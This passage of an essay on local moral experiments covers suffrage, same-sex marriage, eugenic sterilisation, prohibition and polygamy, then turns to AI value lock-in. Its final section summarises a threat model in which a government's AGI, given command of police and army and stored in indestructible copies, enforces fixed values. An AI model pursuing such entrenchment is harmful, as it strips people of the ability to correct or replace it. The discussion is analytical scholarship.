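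Women's suffrage had won local majorities while it was still a minority position nationally, and then it won a national majority, as supporters of jurisdictional diversity would hope. But Swiss men were also under other pressures. By 1971 nearly every other country in Europe let women vote, and the Swiss government wanted to sign the European Convention on Human Rights, which was awkward while Swiss women still could not vote.

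The men of Appenzell Innerrhoden, the canton with the fewest people, kept women from voting on cantonal questions for another 19 years. They decided these questions by raising their hands at an open-air assembly, and they refused to admit women to it in 1973, 1982 and April 1990. By the 1990 vote, women could take part in cantonal politics in every other canton, including the neighbouring ones. More evidence about the effects was unlikely to persuade men who were defending a tradition. In November 1990 the Federal Supreme Court ruled that the canton had to let women vote.

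## Same-sex marriage in the Netherlands and Massachusetts

Denmark began to register same-sex partnerships in October 1989, more than eleven years before any country let same-sex couples marry. Registered couples had most of the rights of married ones but could not adopt children. Norway, Sweden and Iceland passed very similar laws within seven years. The Netherlands created a registered partnership for couples of any sex in 1998, then opened marriage to same-sex couples in 2001.

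| Place | Date | Change | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1 October 1989 | Registered partnership | Parliament |
| Netherlands | 1 April 2001 | Marriage | Parliament |
| Belgium | 1 June 2003 | Marriage | Parliament |
| Ontario | 10 June 2003 | Marriage | The province's highest court |
| Massachusetts | 17 May 2004 | Marriage | The state's highest court |

By late 2026, between 38 and 40 countries had same-sex marriage, depending on the list. GCN's *Nepal Supreme Court delivers landmark ruling in favour of same-sex marriage* lists Nepal as the 40th. In July 2026, 11 of the 27 European Union members still did not recognise same-sex marriage, according to RTP's *Onze países da UE não reconhecem casamento entre pessoas do mesmo sexo* (2026).

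Excluding Nepal, ten countries had legalized same-sex marriage nationwide by the end of 2010, another eighteen by the end of 2020, and another ten by the end of 2025. Zhang writes in *A world still divided on LGBTQ rights* that the Dutch law "spurred" the others to follow, but she gives no evidence for this, and the dates alone aren't evidence of it. Judges made several of the early decisions and have to publish their reasons, so their influences are easier to trace than those of Wyoming's legislators, whose debate nobody recorded.

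### What judges took from other courts

Massachusetts's highest court decided *Goodridge v. Department of Public Health* by four votes to three in November 2003. Critics called the ruling judicial activism and said that legislatures should make such a large change (Henry, 2026, *The landmark Massachusetts ruling that reshaped American constitutional history*).

The majority had decided that the ban was unconstitutional, but did not want to abolish marriage for everyone while the law was rewritten. They noted that the Ontario Court of Appeal had just faced a similar problem in *Halpern et al. v. Attorney General of Canada* (2003), and adopted its solution. The Ontario judges had kept the old idea of a voluntary and exclusive union for life, but replaced "one man and one woman" with "two persons". The Massachusetts version was "the voluntary union of two persons as spouses, to the exclusion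 of all others".

The Massachusetts judges said that they agreed with Ontario's remedy. This is stronger evidence of Ontario's influence than the similar wording, because both courts were adapting an English definition from 1866. The Massachusetts judges also cited decisions from Hawaii, Alaska, Vermont and British Columbia, along with an Arizona decision that went the other way.

It's less clear that the Ontario ruling affected which side won. Seven couples had filed the Massachusetts case in April 2001, and their lawyers argued it in March 2003, three months before that ruling. The judges might have reached the same result without it. But the decision was four to three, so anything that reassured one judge could have decided the case.

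Neither the Ontario Court of Appeal nor the Massachusetts court relied on results from the Netherlands to answer predictions of harm. Canada's government warned that no-fault divorce had destabilised marriage in ways nobody expected, and that admitting same-sex couples might do the same. The Ontario court called this speculative and said that restricting a constitutional right required "cogent evidence". The Massachusetts court mentioned no-fault divorce as one of several changes that marriage had survived despite people's fears.

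These rulings depended on which side had the burden of proof. People seeking a reform can win in court before anyone has tried it if the government must show that it is harmful, but if they must show that it is safe, they need results from a place that has already tried it. Courts that treat marriage as a right can therefore adopt the reform early, when other places offer little evidence about its effects.

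Later judges cited these cases. South African judges discussed both rulings before their country adopted same-sex marriage in 2006. When the U.S. Supreme Court extended same-sex marriage nationwide in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), the majority attached a long list of earlier decisions and state laws. These citations show that the judges knew of the earlier rulings, but not that the rulings changed their minds.

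Couples who marry abroad can also seek recognition in a country that doesn't allow same-sex marriage. Fakti.bg's *Historic ruling in Japan* describes two women, one Japanese and one French, who married in France in 2018. The mayor of Amagasaki refused to register the marriage, but in December 2026 a family court ordered the city to accept their French certificate. According to CNA's *Japan court recognises overseas same-sex marriage in first-of-its-kind ruling, lawyers say* (2026), the couple's lawyers hoped the decision would set a precedent. The decision covers only this couple, and Japan's Supreme Court has yet to rule on six larger cases. As with Poland's registry offices, the pressure to recognise a foreign marriage doesn't depend on how same-sex marriage has worked out in the country where the couple wed.

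### Two governments without Christian Democrats

The parliaments of the Netherlands and Belgium, the first two countries to open marriage to same-sex couples, both did so within seven years of Christian Democrats leaving government. In 1994 the Netherlands got its first government since 1918 without a Christian Democratic or other religious party, and in 1999 Belgium got its first since 1958 without Christian Democrats.

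This is a good example of a common cause. In both countries, secular parties had waited decades to govern without religious partners, and their agendas included legalising euthanasia as well as same-sex marriage. They might have passed the same marriage law even without any contact between the two countries.

But the change of government explains when Belgium acted better than it explains why Belgium chose marriage. Belgium had created a limited status called legal cohabitation in 1998, and its politicians could have expanded that into something like Denmark's partnerships. Instead they opened marriage to same-sex couples, soon after the Netherlands had shown that this was legally possible. Most Belgians speak Dutch, so they almost certainly knew about the Dutch law.

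The political scientist Kelly Kollman used case histories of Western democracies in *Same-Sex Unions: The Globalization of an Idea* (2007) and a later book to study why so many governments recognised same-sex couples in such a short period. She found that domestic conditions alone could not explain it. In her account, activists and officials working across borders had built an international norm that treated recognition as a human right. Countries' responses depended on how religious they were and how much authority their politicians gave to international norms. Canada and the United States, for instance, had similar movements, but American politicians paid much less attention to what other countries considered a right.

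Phillip Ayoub reached a related conclusion in *When States Come Out* (2016), which compares European countries that recognised gay rights early with those that did so later. He used statistics on countries' laws and fieldwork in Poland and Slovenia. He found that domestic conditions such as wealth mattered more among early adopters, while ties to other countries, through activists, international organisations and the flow of information, mattered more among later ones.

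These studies are the best evidence so far on whether ties matter after accounting for local conditions. But they mostly measure ties to international networks, not to the Netherlands in particular, and a country with strong ties could adopt the reform because it wanted to belong. Neither study shows that lawmakers looked closely at Dutch marriages, which points to emulation more than learning.

### What happened to marriage

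In 2004 the American writer Stanley Kurtz argued that recognising same-sex couples in Scandinavia and the Netherlands had helped separate marriage from parenthood, so more people were having children without marrying. A local trial could test opponents' prediction that recognition would have this effect.

The raw Dutch figures looked bad for marriage. The annual number of marriages fell 18%, from about 88,000 in 2000 to about 72,000 in 2005. The share of births outside marriage rose from about 11% in 1990 to 25% in 2000 and 44% in 2010, so it rose faster in the decade after the reform.

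The economist M. V. Lee Badgett replied that the same changes were happening in countries that had not recognised same-sex couples. During the 1990s the average share of births outside marriage rose from 36% to 44% in European countries that adopted partnership laws, and from 15% to 23% in those that did not. The comparison is simple:

(44 − 36) − (23 − 15) = 8 − 8 = 0

The countries with partnership laws began with many more births outside marriage than those without, but their increase was no larger. In the following decade, the share of births outside marriage rose almost as much in the Czech Republic, which did not have same-sex marriage, as in the Netherlands. The Czech share went from about 22% in 2000 to 40% in 2010.

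Badgett also interviewed Dutch couples for *When Gay People Get Married* (2009). She argued that cohabitation had been growing in the Netherlands long before the reform, and that the new law had changed same-sex couples' lives without changing what marriage meant to everyone else. Interviews with same-sex couples are weak evidence about different-sex couples, so the population figures matter more.

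Mircea Trandafir's 2014 study is the most careful test of the Dutch case. He built a synthetic Netherlands, a weighted average of other rich countries chosen so that its marriage rate closely followed the Dutch rate before the reforms. If same-sex marriage had discouraged couples from marrying, the real rate should have fallen below the synthetic one. He found no significant effect from either the 1998 partnership law or the 2001 marriage law. He found the same overall result in records of individual first marriages, although people in more liberal groups seem to have married somewhat less and those in more conservative groups somewhat more.

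American states offered more places to compare. Laura Langbein and Mark Yost's *Same-Sex Marriage and Negative Externalities* (2009) used state data from 1990 to 2004 and found no significant harmful effect on marriage, divorce, abortion, births outside marriage or the share of households with children headed by women. But by the end of 2004 only Massachusetts had same-sex marriage, and it had been legal there for less than eight months. Douglas Allen and Joseph Price pointed out in 2015 that one state could not support such a broad conclusion. With so little data, the study would probably have missed a moderate harm.

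Marcus Dillender's *The Death of Marriage?* (2014) used data up to 2010, by which time several more states had legalized same-sex marriage. He found no evidence that legalization reduced marriage between men and women. Marriage did fall where states offered domestic partnerships to opposite-sex couples. If he is right, opening domestic partnerships to everyone as a compromise to protect marriage could harm it more than same-sex marriage would, because it gives all couples an alternative to marrying.

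In 2024 Benjamin Karney and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed nearly 100 studies in *Twenty Years of Legal Marriage for Same-Sex Couples in the United States*. They found no good evidence of the harms that opponents had predicted. They also did their own analysis and found that new marriages rose by about 10% overall after states legalised same-sex marriage, and by 1 to 2% among different-sex couples.

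The 10% rise is probably not lasting. Pew Research Center reports that same-sex couples generally make up less than 4% of marriages in places where they can marry, so couples who had waited years to marry must have accounted for much of the early rise. The small increase among different-sex couples is harder to explain and could have another cause. Still, two decades of data do not show the fall that opponents had predicted.

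None of this could move opponents who thought marriage was by definition between a man and a woman.

### Who waited for the results

The early followers of the Netherlands did not wait for evidence from the Dutch trial. Belgium's parliament passed its same-sex marriage law less than two years after the first Dutch weddings, too soon to know much about their effects. Massachusetts followed after three years because of a court ruling, and the judges did not rely on the Dutch results.

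Massachusetts legislators voted on banning same-sex marriage both before and after they had seen it in practice. In March 2004, they voted 105 to 92 for a constitutional amendment that would have banned same-sex marriage and created civil unions instead. The amendment needed a second vote after the next election, and in September 2005 it lost 157 to 39. Brian Lees, a Republican who had sponsored it, said that marriages had begun and "life has not changed for the citizens of the commonwealth", except for those who could now marry.

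A politician who had backed a ban changed his vote after watching sixteen months of weddings, which is close to the learning that supporters of local trials hope for. But some of the 157 legislators who rejected the compromise did so because they wanted a stricter ban. Legislators had also faced voters in November 2004, and those who defended the ruling had generally kept their seats, so they also learned that the issue was safe for their careers.

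In 2010, with same-sex marriage still in dispute in California, a federal judge in San Francisco held a trial on the state's ban. A psychologist testified that marriage and divorce rates in Massachusetts were no different in the four years after it allowed same-sex marriage than in the four years before. The judge used this evidence in finding that same-sex marriage would not affect other couples' marriages.

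The pace of adoption is also consistent with countries learning from early adopters, since more countries legalised same-sex marriage as evidence accumulated. But it is equally consistent with changing public opinion. According to the Pew Research Center, American support for same-sex marriage rose by about 1.3 percentage points a year between 2001 and 2023. Support also rose in states that banned it, where people were watching the same television programmes and getting to know openly gay relatives.

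### Attitudes after the law changed

Same-sex marriage is more popular where it is legal, but public support may have led to the law. In *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias* (2019), Eugene Ofosu and colleagues tried to separate the law's effect on attitudes from the effect of attitudes on the law. They used about a million responses from 2005 to 2016 on Project Implicit, a public website where visitors stated their feelings about gay people and took a timed sorting task. Visitors who sorted gay faces with unpleasant words faster than with pleasant ones got a higher score for implicit bias.

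Both kinds of bias were already falling, and they fell roughly twice as fast after a state adopted same-sex marriage. But in the 15 states where it became legal only through the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling, bias rose afterwards. The researchers concluded that people can learn from a law what those around them think, and that they may resent a law imposed from outside.

If that is correct, it is an important argument for letting jurisdictions decide for themselves. There are several reasons to doubt it:

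- The website's visitors were volunteers, and different people took part each month. A change in who visited could look like a change in attitudes.
- The 15 states had only about eighteen months of data after the ruling, and most of that time overlapped with the 2016 presidential campaign.
- The remaining 35 states had not all chosen the reform. Only 16 adopted it through their own legislatures, voters or state courts, and federal judges imposed it on most of the rest.

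The last problem is the most serious. Federal court rulings brought same-sex marriage to Utah and Oklahoma in October 2014, against the wishes of their governments, yet the study groups both states with Vermont. It therefore compares states that got the reform earlier with those that got it last, and only loosely compares states that chose it with states that were forced to accept it.

Other research has found little sign of a backlash in public opinion. In *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, Benjamin Bishin and colleagues (2016) ran experiments in which people read about advances in gay rights, and compared opinion before and after the Supreme Court's 2013 rulings. They found no increase in hostility in either case. Andrew Flores and Scott Barclay (2016) interviewed the same Americans more than once and found that negative attitudes declined most in states that had newly adopted same-sex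 marriage.

Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2017) surveyed people before and after the 2015 national ruling. People came to think that other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage, but their own opinions did not change. This suggests that law may change attitudes more slowly, since people who think a view is becoming normal may be more willing to voice it or less willing to oppose it.

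In 2006, 57% of Virginia voters approved a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage. A federal court overrode the ban in 2014 and legalized same-sex marriage there. In November 2026, voters replaced the ban with constitutional protection for same-sex marriage. Support was about 56% according to Instinct Magazine's *Virginia Backs Gay Marriage, But LGBTQ+ Families Face Another Fight*, or 57% according to News Facts Network's *Virginia Voters Remove Same-Sex Marriage Ban From State Constitution*. The court ruling didn't prevent this reversal, but it may not have caused it either, because Virginia's population and politics changed a lot in those twenty years.

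### Opposition before the first wedding

A place that moves early on a reform can make other places less likely to adopt it, and Hawaii did so without marrying any same-sex couples. In 1993 its highest court ruled that the state needed a very strong reason to deny same-sex couples marriage licences, and sent the case back for trial. Many Americans expected Hawaii to allow such marriages and feared that their own states would have to recognise them.

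In September 1996 Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act, by 342 votes to 67 in the House and 85 to 14 in the Senate. The act denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages and let each state refuse to recognise those performed in other states. Hawaii's trial judge ruled for the couples that December, but put the decision on hold. In 1998 Hawaii's voters amended the state constitution to let the legislature restrict marriage to opposite-sex couples. Alaska's voters passed a ban the same year, after a judge there ruled for a gay couple.

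Massachusetts provoked a larger reaction. Thirteen states added bans on same-sex marriage to their constitutions in 2004, and 30 had them by 2012. Few of those states were about to adopt same-sex marriage, so the bans may not have delayed many weddings at first. But a constitutional ban is much harder to remove than an ordinary law, so the bans made it harder for states to follow Massachusetts once local opinion had changed.

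These bans do not necessarily contradict the studies that found no backlash. The historian Michael Klarman argued in *From the Closet to the Altar* (2012) that court victories set off strong political opposition, although they also brought the reform closer in the long run. Bishin and his colleagues think politicians and religious organisations led this opposition, rather than a public that had turned more hostile. These accounts can both be right, because most Americans already opposed same-sex marriage in 1996, and Hawaii gave organised opponents a reason to put existing opinion into law.

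Something similar may have happened between countries. The Russian region of Ryazan banned "propaganda" about homosexuality to minors in 2006, and several other regions copied it before Russia passed a national law in 2013, which it extended to adults in 2022. Hungary passed restrictions in 2021, Kyrgyzstan in 2023, Georgia and Bulgaria in 2024, and Kazakhstan's parliament at the end of 2025. GCN's *Number of countries criminalising same-sex acts grew for first time* reports that at least 63 countries now limit expression on the subject and that 65 criminalise same-sex acts, after the first increase in almost a decade. In 2026 Ghana's parliament passed a bill that would require people to report suspected same-sex relationships to the police, according to Zhang.

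The political scientist Meredith Weiss calls some of this opposition an "anticipatory countermovement", because opponents organise against demands that hardly anyone in their own country has made. Their leaders often cite same-sex marriage in Western Europe as what they are trying to keep out. In such countries the Dutch reform became an example to avoid, much as Rhode Island did for Connecticut.

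This evidence needs the same caution as the evidence for reform, since leaders who needed a domestic enemy might have chosen this one even if the Netherlands had not legalized same-sex marriage. The evidence of copying is strongest in Kyrgyzstan, where a bill introduced in 2014 closely followed the wording of the Russian law.

### Learning from defeats

Jurisdictions that adopted same-sex marriage later had no failed trial to learn from. Bermuda is the only jurisdiction to have adopted the reform and ended up without it. Courts there allowed same-sex marriage in 2017, the legislature replaced it with domestic partnerships, and after further court cases the couples lost the final appeal in 2022. The reform ended because local opponents had more power, and nobody showed that the marriages had done any harm.

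But campaigners did learn from their own defeats. Lawyers at GLAD, a New England legal group, saw voters in Hawaii and Alaska change their constitutions to overturn or block court victories. In 2001 GLAD filed a marriage case in Massachusetts, where amending the constitution takes years and legislators must approve a change more than once. Because of that delay, the state's legislators had seen sixteen months of weddings before they voted again.

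Early campaigns for same-sex marriage talked mostly about rights and benefits, and lost nearly every statewide vote. Research for the campaign group Freedom to Marry found that many voters thought they had married for love but that gay couples wanted to marry for the benefits. Later advertisements featured long-committed couples and their parents. In November 2012, voters approved same-sex marriage in Maryland, Washington and Maine, where they had rejected it three years earlier, and Minnesota's voters rejected a constitutional ban.

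## Whether the same process spreads bad laws as readily

Most people in the places that adopted religious toleration, votes for women and same-sex marriage now approve of them, so these reforms are a poor sample of what local trials produce. Suppose a hundred places each try a different moral idea, of which fifty are good and fifty are bad, and a fifth of each kind spreads. Ten good laws and ten bad ones become general. A historian who later picks out the ten good ones will find that local trials have a splendid record, although the process did nothing to favour them. The comparison that matters is between two chances:

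P(a law spreads, if it is good) and P(a law spreads, if it is bad)

Estimating the second requires laws that people now condemn.

Researchers have a related problem, because they usually study policies they already know have spread. Jordan (2019), in *What Happens in Your State Doesn't Stay in Your State*, studied a large collection of American ballot measures from 1902 to 2016, nearly half of which never spread to another state. Leaving out the measures that had spread little or not at all doubled the apparent effect of learning.

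### Compulsory sterilisation

Indiana passed the world's first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, according to The Conversation's *Forced sterilization policies in the US targeted minorities and those with disabilities*. The law came out of eugenics, a movement that wanted to improve the human race by controlling who had children. *Progress in Sterilization Legislation* (1913) reports that the law required each state institution for "confirmed criminals, idiots, imbeciles and rapists" to take on two surgeons, who examined inmates together with its own physician. If they judged that an inmate should not have children and was unlikely to improve, the surgeons could operate without the inmate's consent.

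Forced sterilisation had failed elsewhere first, as women's suffrage had before Wyoming adopted it. *The Limits of Morality* (Toner, Schmutzler and colleagues, 2019) describes a failed Michigan bill of 1897 to castrate criminals. In 1905 Pennsylvania's governor, Samuel Pennypacker, vetoed a sterilisation law because it would "inflict cruelty upon a helpless class in the community".

Thirty-one states followed Indiana in passing sterilisation laws. They sterilised more than 60,000 people, about 20,000 of them in California, according to Kaelber's *Eugenics*. Denmark passed a sterilisation law in 1929, and Germany modelled its 1933 law on those of Indiana and California. German doctors sterilised about 350,000 people by Kaelber's count, or 400,000 by The Conversation's. Sweden allowed sterilisation without consent from 1935 to 1975, while a British bill failed in 1931, as *Our values and our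 historical understanding of psychiatrists* records.

### What the followers learned

The sterilisation laws meet the five tests for influence at least as well as the three approved reforms do. People elsewhere knew about Indiana's law. The American Medical Association's journal published a summary of the state laws in response to many enquiries. People could also look at reported results. *Vasectomy and Eugenics* (1911), a note in a medical journal, reported that surgeons had operated on several hundred people in Indiana without physical harm, and that inmates had become much easier to look after.

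Those results told doctors that the operation was safe and told wardens that it was convenient. They didn't tell anyone what it had meant to the inmates. Nor could they show whether the law was achieving its purpose. EBSCO explains that "normal" people go on passing harmful genes to the next generation. This happens with recessive conditions, which appear only in people who inherit two copies of a gene. Let q be the share of all copies of the gene that are the harmful version. A share q² of the population then has the condition. If none of those people has children, after n generations q falls to:

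q / (1 + nq)

If q is 0.01, one person in 10,000 has the condition, and halving q takes 100 generations, or about 2,500 years. The geneticist Reginald Punnett published a similar calculation in 1917. More than a dozen states passed sterilisation laws after that.

Legislators did learn from defeats in court, and what they learned helped sterilisation laws spread further. By 1920 New Jersey, Nevada and New York had lost their laws, and courts elsewhere had objected that inmates got no proper hearing. Harry Laughlin, who ran the Eugenics Record Office in New York, drafted a model law to survive such challenges. Virginia based its 1924 law closely on his text, according to *Medical genetics and genomic medicine in the United States of America*. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one. Louis Brandeis, who five years later praised the states as laboratories,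 voted with the majority. Eight more states then passed sterilisation laws, some to replace earlier ones.

Toner and colleagues tested for learning statistically, with an event history analysis of 48 states from 1900 to 1940. They expected a state to be more likely to pass a sterilisation law when more of its neighbours had one. Their abstract reports evidence of learning, but the effect ran the other way. A state whose neighbours had all adopted had 0.028 times the adoption rate of one whose neighbours had not, a fall of about 97%. For a state with five neighbours, a single adoption among them would multiply the rate by:

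0.028^(1/5) ≈ 0.49

They suggest that legislators were waiting to see how neighbouring states fared. That would be a creditable kind of learning, but stubborn opposition could produce the same result. By 1913 Indiana, Iowa and Wisconsin all had sterilisation laws, and Illinois, which borders all three, never passed one. A state like Illinois stays in the data for decades with many adopting neighbours, which lowers the estimate even if its legislators paid no attention to those neighbours.

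The data also contain mistakes. They date Pennsylvania's adoption to 1905, despite the veto, and leave out Connecticut, which had a law by 1909. With only 33 adoptions, a few errors could matter.

A more plausible finding is that states adopted the reform much faster if they had what political scientists call a "moralistic" culture, in which people expect government to improve society. The states keenest to improve society were therefore among the quickest to adopt one of the worst reforms of the century.

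### Prohibition and polygamy

Maine banned the sale of alcohol in 1851, and about a dozen states followed within four years. Most of them soon repealed or weakened their bans, but another wave of states tried prohibition from the 1880s. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which had carried the suffrage campaign to New Zealand, was prominent in the campaign for these bans. More than half the states were dry by the time the Eighteenth Amendment imposed prohibition on the whole country in 1920. The Twenty-first Amendment repealed the Eighteenth in 1933.

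The state trials gave a misleading picture of what national prohibition would do. A dry state usually had wet neighbours, so for many years its drinkers could order whisky by mail or take a train to buy it, and few needed a smuggler. National prohibition cut off those legal supplies and left the trade to criminals. Local trials cannot reveal some harms because they appear only when every place adopts a law.

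Utah's Mormons tried a minority moral position that did not spread. In 1852 their church publicly announced that men could have several wives, and most of the territory's settlers accepted this, though only a minority practised it. Congress banned polygamy in the territories in 1862. When the ban had little effect, Congress passed harsher laws in 1882 and 1887, under which officials jailed more than a thousand men and seized church property. The church renounced new plural marriages in 1890, and Utah became a state in 1896 with a constitution that prohibited plural marriage.

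Critics said that polygamy enslaved women, and some eastern suffragists hoped that Utah's women would vote it out after they gained the vote in 1870. The women had not done so by 1887, when Congress took away their vote, and thousands of them went to public meetings to defend polygamy. But Ann Eliza Young, who left the Mormon leader Brigham Young in 1873, toured the country describing how miserable plural wives were, so outsiders could believe whichever women they preferred.

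Congress had condemned polygamy long before women in Utah could vote, and it ended the trial there by force. It could have done the same to a good idea that was equally unpopular, so Utah should not count as a case in which the process eliminated a bad one.

### What governments copy

We can't tell from a few notorious laws how often bad policies spread, so larger studies are useful. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) collected 602 state policies from the 1950s to the 2010s, on subjects including guns, taxes and abortion. They estimated how a state's chance of adopting a policy changed when similar states already had it. They measured similarity by distance, population and economy, presidential vote, and party control of the state government.

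Until about 2000, distance was the best predictor, and states tended to adopt what nearby states had. Distance still matters about as much as it did, but party control has overtaken it. In the 2010s a state had about a 5% chance of adopting a given policy in a given year. For a state under one party's full control, the coefficient on adoption by other states under the same party was 0.64. If those states had adopted far more often than chance would predict, the odds would rise by a factor of:

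exp(0.64) ≈ 1.9

That would take a 5% chance to about 9%. The coefficient for nearby states was 0.42, which would take it to about 7%.

Voters' preferences explain little of this party effect. DellaVigna and Kim also looked at a smaller group of policies that economists had evaluated, and found that party politics had come to influence the spread of both those that worked and those that didn't.

These patterns are mostly descriptive and do not prove that one state's choice caused another's. The data also leave out repeals, so they can't show how often states tried a bad policy and then repealed it. Still, the patterns fit Craig Volden's remark in Batten School's *Why Do Bad Policies So Often Spread But Good Ones Don’t?* that people fight over state policies "often without waiting to see how well the policies actually work".

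Moral questions seem to make learning harder. *Substantive and Political Learning among the US States* (2022) compares instrumental and symbolic abortion laws that states passed between 1993 and 2016. Instrumental laws, such as special regulations for abortion clinics, aim at a practical effect, while symbolic laws mainly declare a position. States learned from each other's experience with the clinic regulations, but on symbolic laws they appear to have learned mainly political lessons. Even learning from the regulations' practical effects does not favour just laws, because supporters and opponents of abortion would draw opposite conclusions from the same clinic closures.

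*The Diffusion of Morality Policies* uses event history analysis to compare state bans on same-sex marriage, medical marijuana laws and anti-obesity laws. The more an issue involved moral values, the less legislators learned from other states. On the issue that involved them most, legislators drew heavily on states with a similar moral outlook, but on the other two they also looked at states that disagreed with them. Three policies are too few to establish a general rule. But if the pattern holds, supporters of a minority moral position will find it especially hard to get the attention of the people they most need to persuade.

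### When a trial reveals a wrong

Shipan and Volden (2021), in *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)*, argue that good policies spread and bad ones disappear when policymakers can observe others' experiments, have time to learn from them, and have the right expertise and incentives. Sterilisation laws met at least the first two conditions. Institutions counted their operations, and Georgia had thirty years to study other states' laws before passing its own in 1937. Experts were also plentiful, but many were eugenicists.

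A stricter proposal is that a trial reveals a wrong only if the people it harms can vote, speak or leave. Each of these gives outsiders something to notice, such as a lost election, a public complaint or a stream of emigrants. The opponent of reform in the earlier example was 80% sure of serious harm, and a quiet decade cut that to 31%, because she gave a harmful law only a 10% chance of such quiet. That low chance assumes that the victims could complain. If they are locked up, it might be 85%, and her confidence should fall only to:

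(0.8 × 0.85) / (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.79

She has learned almost nothing, but there is a danger that she will treat this decade like the other one and conclude that the law is safe.

The laws in this section fit the proposal fairly well, with polygamy the hardest to place.

| Law | Who was harmed | Could they vote, speak or leave? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterilisation in Indiana | Inmates of state institutions | Hardly at all | 1907 to 1974, with a gap in the 1920s |
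| National prohibition | Drinkers, brewers and bystanders to gang violence | Yes | 1920 to 1933 |
| Polygamy in Utah | Some plural wives, though many denied it | Partly | 1852 to 1890 |

Prohibition also annoyed tens of millions of people, and the Depression gave governments a strong reason to tax alcohol again, whereas sterilisation harmed a small group whom most voters never met. A small group may lose every vote even when all its members can take part, so voting is probably the least useful of the three protections for a minority.

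Speaking doesn't help much either if nobody believes the speaker. *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah* describes a teenage girl who told her religious leader in 1928 that a relative had repeatedly raped her. He did not believe her, and the state hospital diagnosed her as a "moron" and sterilised her. Forty-five years later, a teenage boy at a state training school objected violently when he learned that he was due for the operation, because he wanted children, but in time he resigned himself to it. The US Supreme Court heard Carrie Buck's case, *Buck v. Bell*, but her lawyer had sat on the board of the institution that wanted to sterilise her.

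The word "only" in the proposal is too strong, because other people can speak for those who can't. Children working in American mills could not vote and seldom had anywhere else to go, but inspectors and photographers showed the public what was happening to them. Some people also see a wrong without any trial. Pennypacker called sterilisation cruel two years before Indiana's law. *The Sterilisation of the Unfit* (1913), in another medical journal, pointed out that sterilisation would take away "a right as old as the human race". Every legislature that later voted for sterilisation had access to these objections.

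So a better version of the condition is that someone the public will believe must be able to see the harm and have a reason to report it. Victims are usually in the best position to do this, but others may be able to as well.

By this condition, the three approved reforms were unusually easy to judge. Wives in Wyoming who thought the vote had ruined their marriages could have told a newspaper or voted for candidates who promised repeal. Dissenters in Pennsylvania could publish their complaints or leave. Reforms like these give people more ways to object, including to the reform itself. A law that shuts people away leaves few complaints on record whether or not it is cruel, and legislators elsewhere may take the lack of complaints as a reason to copy it.

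### Smaller errors that can last for decades

Defenders of local trials can reply that even when a trial goes unnoticed as a wrong, it harms fewer people than the same mistake made nationally. About sixteen states never passed a sterilisation law, so many Americans were never at risk from one. Kaelber estimates that Germany sterilised 75 to 80 people per 100,000 each year at its peak, against 18 in Delaware and about 9 in the Canadian province of Alberta. The United States had about 125 million people in the 1930s. At the lower German rate, the yearly number would have been:

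125,000,000 × 75 / 100,000 ≈ 94,000

That is more people in one year than the states sterilised in seven decades. Germany was a dictatorship, so the comparison exaggerates what a national law in America would have done. But even at Delaware's peak rate, the whole country would have reached 60,000 sterilisations in less than three years.

Sweden, a democracy with a national law, is a fairer comparison. It also sterilised about 60,000 people, according to EBSCO, although its population was about a twentieth of America's. Many of those people had formally consented, some under pressure, so comparing the totals overstates the gap. Britain's central government, however, avoided the mistake. A single national decision is a larger gamble, which may turn out better or much worse.

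The reply is less convincing about how long the harm lasted. Americans knew about the Nazi programme by the end of the Second World War, but some states sterilised more people in the 1950s and 1960s than before, according to The Conversation. Opponents had to win repeal one state at a time, and success in one state did little for people in the others. North Carolina kept its sterilisation law until 2003, according to Toner and colleagues. By contrast, one amendment ended national prohibition, although states could keep their own bans and Mississippi did so until 1966.

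National power would not necessarily have ended sterilisation sooner. The Supreme Court helped to spread it, and *Centering disability visibility in reproductive health care* notes that the Court has never overturned *Buck v. Bell*. Sweden's single national law lasted forty years. The number of jurisdictions seems to have affected how many people the mistake harmed more than how soon anyone corrected it. Riker's complaint about local power therefore applies to central power too, whenever local and national officials agree that the victims don't count.

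The reply also depends on people being able to move to the places that avoided the mistake. Massachusetts never passed a sterilisation law, but a woman in a locked ward in Virginia could not move there.

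## Whether uniform AI defaults would stop local trials: the arguments

Every local trial needed a place that could act differently from its neighbours. AI might make it harder for places to differ if people everywhere use the same few systems to think about right and wrong, draft laws and run public offices. Writers in several fields have made parts of this argument, but few discuss jurisdictions.

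### Lock-in and moral exploration

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill warns of value lock-in, an event after which one set of values persists for an extremely long time. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* gives a world government and a dominant AI with fixed rules as possible examples. MacAskill fears lock-in because he expects today's values to contain serious mistakes. "We should not think we're at the end of moral progress," he told the Dwarkesh Podcast. He would prefer future values to be "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory", a phrase that *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes from the book.

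MacAskill wants political experiments for the same reason. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, cites passages in which MacAskill welcomes them and distrusts world government because it could make cultures too alike. But according to Schliesser, the only political experiment MacAskill mentions with approval is Deng Xiaoping's charter cities, where China's leaders tried market policies. Those trials had the national government's support, which a minority moral position usually lacks.

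In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill explains how lock-in could happen once somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the thinking people do. He takes the mechanism from Forethought's *AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman:

1. A dominant government writes a constitution and trains an AGI to enforce it.
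2. It puts the AGI in charge of the police and the army, or builds their robots to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that nobody can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that later versions still have the same goals.

A government that ruled the whole world this way would have no rivals to push it to change.

Uniform defaults in a chatbot are much milder, since no army enforces them and developers can revise them with each new model. But if a developer revises a default everywhere on the same day, the old one no longer applies anywhere, so nobody can compare the two. Jefferson could compare Virginia with Pennsylvania, although his comparison was flawed.

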